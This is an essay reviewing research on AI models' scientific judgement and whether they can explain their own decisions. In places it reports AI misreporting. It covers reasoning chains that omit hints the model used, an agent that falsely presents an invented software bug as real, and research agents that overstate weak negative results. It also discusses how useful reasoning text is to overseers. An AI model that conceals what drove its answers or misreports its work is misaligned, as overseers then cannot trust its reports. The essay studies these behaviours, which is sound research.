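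Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected number of citations, and taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high impact. Their judge has taste by that definition. But a paper can attract citations because many people work on its topic, its authors are famous, or it provides a handy tool. Matching papers by field only partly removes these effects. Computer science is a single field in their data, so a pair may contain one paper on a fashionable topic and one on an obscure topic, and a judge could do well by knowing which topics are fashionable.

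In one example, the trained judge correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data. Its written reasoning was that algorithms stay useful for longer, while methods of producing data change quickly. This is a sensible way to predict which kind of paper people will cite, but it doesn't test whether either paper is right.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that Tong and colleagues' judge may respond to popular topics or to how an abstract describes its results. They tried to avoid this by extracting a research goal and an idea, but not the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. They trained a reward model to sort the ideas into five levels by citations per year. The model was right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5 without this training. Guessing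 would be right about 20 per cent of the time, since the five levels were about equally common.

This removes clues about results, but each goal in the data comes with only one idea, so the reward model could be predicting citations from the popularity of the goal. Testing the model on goals without the ideas would show how much of its accuracy comes from the goals alone.

Kale and colleagues also used their reward model to train an idea generator. When its ideas were compared with real papers on the same goals, 51.7 per cent were rated as impactful, up from 30.7 per cent before any training. A version trained only to imitate ideas from past papers scored 26.6 per cent, worse than the untrained model. Imitation had also failed for persuasion. Here it probably failed because most of the ideas the model copied came from papers with modest citation counts. The reward model was trained on a separate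 set of papers labelled by how well cited they were, so it could learn what distinguished the successful ideas.

Other evidence suggests that citations are a poor guide to quality. *Large language models and responsible research evaluation* (Thelwall, 2026) reports that in most fields, language models' estimates of the quality of journal articles match expert judgement more closely than citation measures do. If so, training a model to predict citations could make its judgement worse by an expert's standard. A better test would use pairs of papers that experts and citation counts rank differently, and check which ranking the trained model matches.

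### Proposing what a field will pursue

A researcher has to think of good projects as well as choose between them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents, which can take steps such as searching a library. They gave the agents the research literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

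They summarised each idea under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model checked which headings of a human paper matched those of similar proposals. Rare matches counted for more. A heading had a weight of −log₂ p, where p was the fraction of human papers that matched another human paper under that heading. A heading that matched half the time would have a weight of 1, and one that matched once in 32 papers would have a weight of 5.

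The models reached about 18 per cent of the human level for ideas and 26 per cent for the literature they cited. The human level was low, because the 2026 papers covered only 11 to 14 per cent of one another's weighted headings, compared with roughly 2 per cent for the models. The models often found the problems that people went on to study, but seldom the approaches people used. More proposals and more information about the field made little difference.

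This measure could underrate original ideas, since an idea that nobody pursued in 2026 might be a good one that everybody missed. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the models' proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap for presentation and the largest for chance of success. Proposals that matched no human paper were rated lowest, so it is unlikely that many of them were missed opportunities.

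The human level is still a demanding comparison, because people writing in 2026 could react to one another's work and to new events, while the agents could use nothing later than 2025, a difference the researchers acknowledge. A fairer baseline would be scientists who wrote proposals from the same frozen literature. The measure may also reward vagueness. In the field of machine-learning systems, Llama 4 Scout covered up to 6 per cent of the human ideas, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released 15 months later, never passed 2.4 per cent. The older model is unlikely to have better taste, and broad proposals may just match more papers.

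### When agents carry out the project

Taste also matters after a project begins, because researchers must keep deciding which results to trust and when to change direction. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two then-unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, they gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research question, six days, $3,000 of model access and additional computing credit. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any submission.

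The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident or certain of their verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues then read the logs and identified five recurring failures.

Three of these were mainly failures of judgement. First, the agents could not tell when they had answered a question well enough to publish. They chose directions much like the authors' own, then rejected them based on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. Second, they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and did not fundamentally change course afterwards. Third, when automated reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of redesigning the study.

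Another failure was partly one of judgement. The agents spent less than half of their budget for model access and finished hours early, although their papers did not meet their own standard. A good researcher would have used the time. In the last failure, the agents did not follow instructions, for example about the length of the paper, which is only weak evidence about their taste.

The automated reviews raised many of the problems that the researchers later found, and they never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. This suggests that models can recognise weak research better than they can fix it. But the agents never produced a good paper, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have made the same recommendations.

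A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the failures. Two papers are a very small sample, though. The authors also knew that an AI had written what they were reviewing, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept this risk of bias because the authors know the subject thoroughly. Ordinary peer review is erratic too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions. Bias alone probably doesn't explain the low scores the authors gave, but newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

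As in *IdeaTaste*, the models found reasonable directions but fell short on the approach. A direction can often be found in the published literature, but it is much harder to find there the reasons why one approach will work and another will waste a year.

### Taste formed in conversation

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that those missing reasons circulate mainly in speech. They start from a study Collins published in 2014, in which he sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper claiming that the standard type of detector could not work. A university physics professor had written the paper. One of the group praised its clear text and equations, but they all recognised it as fringe science and declined to study it further.

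Collins drew eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field. Several were about reputation. The physicists had not heard of the author or the journal, and the same few people kept citing one another. Another reason was that attacks on relativity had long ago stopped being interesting. The remaining two were a tacit sense of style and the way a scientist's training directs attention towards some work and away from the rest.

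Collins and Thorne argue from this that scientists decide what to take seriously largely through collective tacit knowledge, which people gain by belonging to a group. In a new area of research, that knowledge forms in conversation within small circles of experts, and only some of it reaches print. Language models learn from what people have written, so they may do well on settled science but should be unreliable on questions that researchers have not yet settled. Marginal Revolution's *What does it mean to understand how a scientific literature is put together?* (2023) similarly argues that researchers often stop taking a paper or method seriously without anyone publishing a refutation, and that citation counts help less than one might expect.

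Several of the results above are what Collins and Thorne would predict. Language models' ratings predicted the two PhD researchers' preferences poorly, although each researcher's ratings predicted the other's well. Models missed the approaches that fields went on to choose. In TASTE, researchers who became strongly confident after talking to a colleague agreed more with people outside that conversation, which is some evidence that talk brings out a shared standard. But the researchers in TASTE agreed only 53 per cent of the time beforehand, and discussion didn't raise agreement overall. If their small community has a collective sense of what is worth doing, it is much weaker than the physicists' sense of what to ignore. Rejecting a fringe paper is probably easier than ranking two respectable proposals.

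The eight reasons also support the argument less than they first appear to. Five of them concern the author, the journal or the pattern of citations, which a model with a search tool could look up. A trained model can learn how much mutual citation is too much from examples of papers that experts accepted and rejected, even if, as Collins and Thorne reply, nobody could state the threshold. The reason that depends most on membership of the group, that training directs attention, came from Collins and not from the physicists.

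A model may not need access to experts' conversations if it can learn from what those conversations lead experts to do. Experts who have discussed a subject cite some papers and not others, and they can rate proposals. Tong and colleagues' judge predicted citations from titles and abstracts alone, and Gu and colleagues' reward models learned much of two researchers' preferences from their ratings. Neither required anyone to put the standard into words. This is the best reply to Collins and Thorne because it is consistent with scientists forming their taste in conversation and contradicts only the claim that a learner has to be present. It also suggests that poor results on TASTE may reflect a lack of suitable feedback more than a limit on what models can learn.

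The reply is weaker for research at the frontier, because citations and ratings appear only after people have formed an opinion. A judge trained on them will therefore lag behind when opinion changes. Collins and Thorne expect such a lag. They point to a trick version of the Monty Hall probability puzzle that ChatGPT failed in 2023 and models passed a year or so later. They attribute the improvement to what people had written about the trick in the meantime, not to better reasoning. Both could have changed in a year, so the example doesn't show which explanation is right. A clearer test would be to have models and specialists judge new claims before anyone had responded in print, then give the same claims to newer models once the written debate was under way. If Collins and Thorne are right, models should do much worse than the specialists at first and catch up only after the debate has been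 published.

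## Whether models can say how they decide

If a model that judges well could also explain its judgements, people could check them and perhaps learn from them. But a convincing explanation can be false, and researchers can't test one without knowing how the model reached its answer. They can rarely find this out for persuasion or research judgement, so most of the evidence comes from simpler tasks.

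### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, adds two-digit numbers. They replaced part of the network with units called features, which are easier to interpret than the network's own units because each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then mapped how the features influenced one another in producing an answer.

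For 36 + 59, the map showed two paths working in parallel.

- The approximate path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produced a sum near 92.
- The last-digit path combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and produced a sum ending in 5.

The model needs both paths to get the answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have given the same answer, so the approximate path can be off by a few units without causing a mistake. The model never has to carry a 1, because the approximate path estimates the whole sum at once.

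When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. This explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but the map contains no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens. The researchers also mapped how the model reached its answer within this conversation and found the same two paths, so it had not switched to the school method.

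Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain in different ways. Training adjusts the weights towards whatever produces correct sums. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written, which describe carrying, so its explanation need not match the method it uses.

The evidence for the two paths is good but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their maps give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successful cases. But they also tested the last-digit feature by changing it in the original model. The same feature was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998, as it should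 if the feature controls the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix, which is also quite unlike carrying.

People give false explanations of this kind too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of its cause. In one of their studies, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings but did not mention its position when explaining their choice. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only heard about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it, so the participants may have been guessing too. This suggests testing whether a model's account of itself is more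 accurate than an outsider's guess.

### Reports of trained-in preferences

An outsider can guess many of a model's preferences, because models have learned what most people like. Researchers can prevent this by training a model to have a preference nobody could guess and then asking about it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices, then asked the models to describe their own tendencies without hinting at the answer in the prompt. The models described the trained-in tendencies with significant accuracy.

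A model asked about its attitude to risk can give only a few answers. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by using numerical preferences.

1. They invented 100 choosers with names such as Macbeth and Thor. Macbeth always chose between flats, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options in a choice differed on the same five attributes, and each chooser had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute.
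2. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser, without showing the models any weights.
3. The trained models made 50 new choices on behalf of each chooser. The researchers used these choices to estimate the weights that the models had actually learned.
4. In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to imagine making such a choice as that chooser and to state only how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

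A chooser picked the option with the higher score:

score = sum of (weight × value of that attribute)

Suppose Macbeth weights natural light at 80 and ceiling height at −40, and two flats differ only in these. The first flat has values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height, so it scores 72 − 32 = 40. The second has values of 0.5 and 0.1, so it scores 40 − 4 = 36. Macbeth chooses the first flat despite its higher ceiling. A model trained on enough of these choices can learn to imitate them, but the training examples never include the weights 80 and −40.

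The table shows the correlations.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the training examples and weights the model learned | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the original, untrained model's report | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and the trained model's report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights and the report after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The trained models could not have produced their reports from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The original models' near-zero correlations confirm this. The trained models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation. The information must have come from changes that training made to the network.

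A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in the learned weights. Plunkett and colleagues gave the models practice in reporting by showing them the correct weights for half of the choosers. On the other half, the correlations rose to about 0.75, close to the best that researchers have found in people, which is about 0.80. People can therefore sometimes report how they decide more accurately than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

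Practice also improved the models' reports about 100 new choosers whose preferences they had not been trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the models were relying on ordinary beliefs, such as which cereal a character would like, and an outsider could guess many of those. Practice with random weights could not have taught the models common sense, but it may have taught them to use the scale better, perhaps by giving negative weights more often. Asking a different model to guess the weights would have helped to show whether the improvement reflected self-knowledge.

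In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to a prompt without writing the answers out. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed as well. But a model could succeed by silently working out its answer and then describing it, without knowing why it would give that answer.

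Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not have been introspecting either. Training on Macbeth's choices might have created two separate dispositions, one to choose as he does and one to report correctly how much weight he gives each factor. Such a report would still count as articulation by this definition, because it matches what drives the behaviour. But if accurate reports are a side effect of brief training on consistent examples, a model may not be able to give them for a skill it learned gradually from millions of documents.

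The test also made explaining a decision easier than usual, because the researchers told the models which five attributes to report on. The hard part for the neonatal nurses was identifying the cues they used. A model that can report how much weight it gives to ceiling height may still be unable to report which features of an argument led it to judge the argument weak.

### Reasoning written before the answer

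Many newer models write a long chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Researchers call it *faithful* if its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that this process is hard to observe directly, so most tests check for inconsistent behaviour.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, it had evidently used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its chain of thought said so. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest,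 the chain of thought argued for the answer without mentioning the hint.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that tests like the hint experiment measure what models mention unprompted, whereas their own experiment asked about specific influences. The figures above therefore don't show whether the models could have reported the hint. The models might have done better if the researchers had asked them directly what had affected their answer.

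Another test uses pairs of questions with opposite answers. For example, a researcher might ask whether one river is longer than another, then swap the rivers and ask again. A model that answers yes both times, with a different argument each time, was probably influenced by something that neither argument mentions, such as a tendency to say yes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

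Researchers can also test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or reworded them. If the final answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted, the model probably did not depend on that part of the text, whereas a changed answer means the text had some influence.

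By 2026, researchers had come to treat faithfulness as variable. *Lie to Me*, which reviews earlier studies, describes it as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In one of these studies, three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but the study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. Other researchers separate faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how useful the reasoning text is to someone watching for problems. Text in which every step is genuine is still of little use to an observer if it leaves out a decisive factor. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the gap between the reasoning text and the final answer. An influence that appears in the reasoning may be missing from the answer, which is the only part many users read.

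These findings are also relevant to TASTE, where models' explanations suggested that they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. The explanations alone would be weak evidence, but the effect of hiding the question supports them.

### Finding what a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied a model's internal representations rather than its explanations. They searched for *verbalizable* representations, which a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. The idea comes from a theory of the human brain in which most processing is automatic and only a small part enters a shared "workspace", where people can describe it and reason with it.

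The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the words the model will go on to produce. The change passes through all the later layers and alters the final activations, from which the model calculates its word probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over many positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

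For a new list of activations h, the lens gives each word a score:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the model's own table for converting final activations into word scores, *norm* rescales the numbers, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. If a pattern at a middle layer tends, across many texts, to make "spider" more likely later, the lens will give "spider" a high score whenever the pattern appears. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the pattern's general tendency to make the word more likely. The lens is built from the effects of activations on the model's output, whereas a probe can find information that the model never uses.

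Gurnee and colleagues then checked whether changing these representations would change the model's reports. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered "soccer". When they swapped the lens direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model named rugby.

To test whether other representations of rugby would have had the same effect, the researchers split the whole internal representation of a concept into a verbalizable part, made from 16 lens directions, and the remainder. The verbalizable part typically carried only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the representation, but it controlled what the model could report. Swapping this part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in only 5 per cent, and this fell to zero when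 the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the verbalizable part at later layers.

Models also use the same representations in silent reasoning. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first has to identify the animal. The lens showed "spider" although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps changed the answer to match the new intermediate step in 70 per cent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. A model that said it had thought of a spider would therefore often be describing one step of its reasoning accurately.

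### Processing outside the verbalizable part

Gurnee and colleagues also found that models can use information without relying on its verbalizable form. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the lens direction for the language, for example from Spanish to French. When asked, the model then said that the Spanish passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when the Spanish text contained an inserted French sentence.

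The swap therefore made the model's report false without changing the skill it described. The report and the skill normally agree because both depend on the same passage. But the experiment shows that a correct answer to "what language is this?" does not prove that the representation behind the answer also guides the writing.

Line lengths gave a similar result. To break lines at a fixed width, a model must keep track of the number of characters. Sonnet 4.5 did this correctly while the lens showed no numbers, and swapping one number's lens direction for another's did not move the line break. Asking the model for the length of a line brought the information into a form it could report. Numbers appeared in the lens, the model answered 46, and the swap now changed its answer to 65.

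Removing the strongest verbalizable representations affected some tasks much more than others. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It became much worse at translation, summaries and multi-step questions, and with the widest removal its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its working. Written steps can apparently replace some of the silent ones, so a chain of thought sometimes contributes to the answer even if it is incomplete.

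When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The model could therefore truthfully report that it had reached 21, but that result does not reveal how it added 4 and 17. The false account of 36 + 59 fits this pattern if the two addition paths lie outside the part of the computation that the model can put into words, though that case involved an older model and a different tracing method.

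A model may leave out information that it could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then began its reply with the option it had not preferred and let it continue. The model argued for the inserted option in 88 per cent of cases. Meanwhile, the lens showed the word "BUT" strongly, far more than when the researchers inserted the model's preferred option. When they inserted a factual error or an obviously wrong account of someone else's preference, the model argued for it only 3 per cent of the time.

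This resembles choice blindness in people, in which someone explains a choice that an experimenter has secretly switched. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, mention choice blindness when discussing the addition case in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They think models probably show a similar split between how they act and how they report acting, but that researchers have not yet documented it well enough. The inserted choices are a closer parallel to choice blindness than the addition case is. The parallel is imperfect, though, because a language model's basic task is to continue text, so it may defend the inserted choice simply to stay consistent with the earlier text.

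Another experiment suggests that learning to state principles can change how a model acts. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it without interruptions in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 for openly admitting the invention to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Suppressing the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. At least in this case, the representations the model had learned to use in explaining itself therefore also affected its behaviour.

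The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and it does not show how concepts relate to one another. It might show "cost" and "fairness", but not a rule such as "mention cost first unless the listener has raised fairness". Verbalizable representations never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations, though much of the rest may be grammar and bookkeeping rather than skill that cannot be put into words, and some may be concepts that the lens missed. Gurnee and colleagues also cannot predict which tasks will depend on verbalizable representations. The main experiments were on Anthropic's own models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

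### Which parts of a skill a model can report

The strongest evidence that models report accurately concerns the intermediate conclusions they reach in silent reasoning, such as the spider or the number 21. Models can also describe broad tendencies they acquired in training. When the factors in a decision are named for them, models can report roughly how much weight they give each one, and these reports improve considerably with practice. They are much less reliable about the procedures that produce their answers, particularly when a task has become automatic, and they often leave out an influence unless asked about it.

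Persuasion and research judgement probably involve some parts that a model can report and others that are automatic. A model choosing between two proposals may silently conclude that one is impractical, and could then report that conclusion accurately. But it may have no more access to what made the proposal look impractical than to the addition paths. Its explanation might then repeat the reasons referees usually give, just as the explanation of 36 + 59 repeated the school method. This would be hard to detect, because those reasons are usually sensible and nobody has traced the model's actual ones.

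Few of these experiments tested persuasion or research judgement, and several of the systems that were best at those tasks gave no reasons. The reward model that chose persuasive replies produced only a score, and BrainBench took the models' predictions from word probabilities. GPT-4.1 learned to pick the better research idea only when it did not have to write out its reasoning, though this does not prove that the skill cannot be put into words.

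Researchers could adapt Plunkett and colleagues' design to research taste. They could train a model to choose between proposals using random weights for novelty, generality and practicality, then ask it to report those weights. They could also leave the criteria unnamed and ask the model what the preferred proposals had in common. This second version would be closer to the nurses' problem, because the model would have to identify the cues as well as report how much they mattered.

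## Whether the skill can be written down and taught

Even if a model cannot explain how it judges, someone else might work it out, much as interviewers identified the cues that the neonatal nurses used. Researchers have tried teaching people what a machine had learned, and have also tried using a language model to write down what human experts do.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It is not a language model, but it is a good test case because it plays better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles.

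They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, as researchers do when they look for truth with probes. Nobody could label examples of an unknown idea, so they used the program's own preferences instead. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

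v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is those after t moves of a worse one. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most activations out. This direction is a candidate for what the program selects moves to increase. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

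Most candidates were useless or already familiar, and two filters removed them.

- *Teachability.* The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- *Novelty.* They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the direction better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

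About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. But the novelty filter compares games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely play could also pass.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to e3. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the defence of Black's king, although it seems to waste time. White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces, which would lose if the pawn had not moved.

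Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
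| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for gains and losses spread this way. The gain would still be statistically significant.

It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers compared their early AlphaZero student with one trained on random positions, but they had no similar comparison for the grandmasters, who may have learned only to look for strange quiet moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway, and they call the study a proof of concept.

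The method does not describe any concept in words. The researchers described the concept in the bishop example roughly as using tactical threats to reach strategic goals, which is far too vague to pick a move with. The grandmasters learned from worked examples, as Polanyi's apprentices did. If the gain is real, people can learn part of a machine's skill that nobody has put into words. But these grandmasters were among the best players in the world and already knew almost everything needed to understand the examples.

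### A language model's account of what tutors do

Some of what organisations call tacit knowledge has simply not been written down. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model questioned simulated employees about an undocumented table of data and recovered everything in 94.9 per cent of runs. The employees could state each fact when asked, so their knowledge was tacit in the sense Collins calls relational.

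Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to recover a skill from behaviour instead. They used real online conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake in mathematics, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. In earlier research, interviews with four expert tutors had produced a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues took this as the best account the experts could give of themselves.

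They then gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced a guide with eight steps, which included beginning by acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and getting the pupil to try again. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations and another that was based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

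The main test used 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics. Each read one of the guides or none, saw three worked examples and replied to five new mistakes by pupils. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted each novice's score from the score of an expert who had answered the same pupil.

| Guide | Experts' lead over novices (points) |
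|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, three steps only | 0.46 |
| The experts' own framework | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations | −0.09 |

The guide from the conversations beat the experts' framework by about 0.5 points, a statistically significant difference. Novices who used it scored about as well as the experts, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so they could have been somewhat worse.

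The advantage of GPT-4o's guide over the experts' framework came mostly from caring, where the gap was 0.8 points. The difference in usefulness was not significant. The framework lists encouragement as only one of many options, whereas GPT-4o's guide makes it the tutor's opening step. About 60 per cent of the replies written with that guide began with a phrase such as "Good try". Experts do this too, and may have thought it too obvious to mention in an interview. If so, GPT-4o identified a useful habit that the experts could easily have stated, not knowledge they were unable to put into words.

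The comparison also doesn't separate the guides' content from their form. The experts' framework is a set of menus for classifying decisions, while GPT-4o's guide is a list of instructions, which a beginner can follow more easily. An editor could have turned the menus into instructions before the test. The novices also saw only one guide of each type, so some of the difference may come from the wording of those particular guides.

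A further check compared the guide from the conversations with general advice on correcting students, taken from university teaching websites. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the two worked about equally well overall, but replies written with the guide scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness. That difference is the better evidence that GPT-4o had learned something specific about teaching mathematics. Nobody tested the general advice on novices.

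GPT-4o both wrote the guides and judged the replies based on them. Scores from xAI's Grok showed a similar pattern. On a sample of replies, experienced tutors' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 for overall ranking, but only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more. Cho and colleagues have good evidence that a model can write a guide that helps beginners imitate experts, but the title of their paper goes further. A guide can help beginners without matching what drives the experts' decisions, but it has to match to count as articulating the experts' skill.

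### Whether rules could ever be enough

The guide and the chess puzzles each taught only part of a skill. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the value lies in the part that isn't taught. His main argument is a proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of readable rules describing its behaviour on every input.
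3. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that applied if-then rules collected from experts.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models, as decades of experience have shown.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the second step.

The fourth premise is true of the expert systems that people built, which contained only the rules that experts could state and programmers had time to enter. But the proof requires every possible set of rules to be weaker than the model, and the history of expert systems cannot establish that. A set of rules that correctly described a model's behaviour on every input would perform exactly as well as the model, so the premise assumes what Cheng wants to prove.

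Cheng has a separate reason to think that no such set of rules could exist. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last cut. Each quantity varies continuously and affects the others. Cheng argues that adding more separate rules can approximate such a skill but never capture it, just as a mosaic can come ever closer to a painting without becoming one.

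Even if rules only approximate a skill, as in the mosaic comparison, a close approximation is often enough. Suppose the correct angle were the square of the gap, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten rules, each giving one angle for a tenth of the range of gaps, could keep the error within 0.095. A hundred rules could keep it within 0.01, and a cook whose hand wavers by more than that would gain nothing from further rules. A language model's output is also a choice among a finite number of tokens, so a description that always led to the same choice would be accurate enough.

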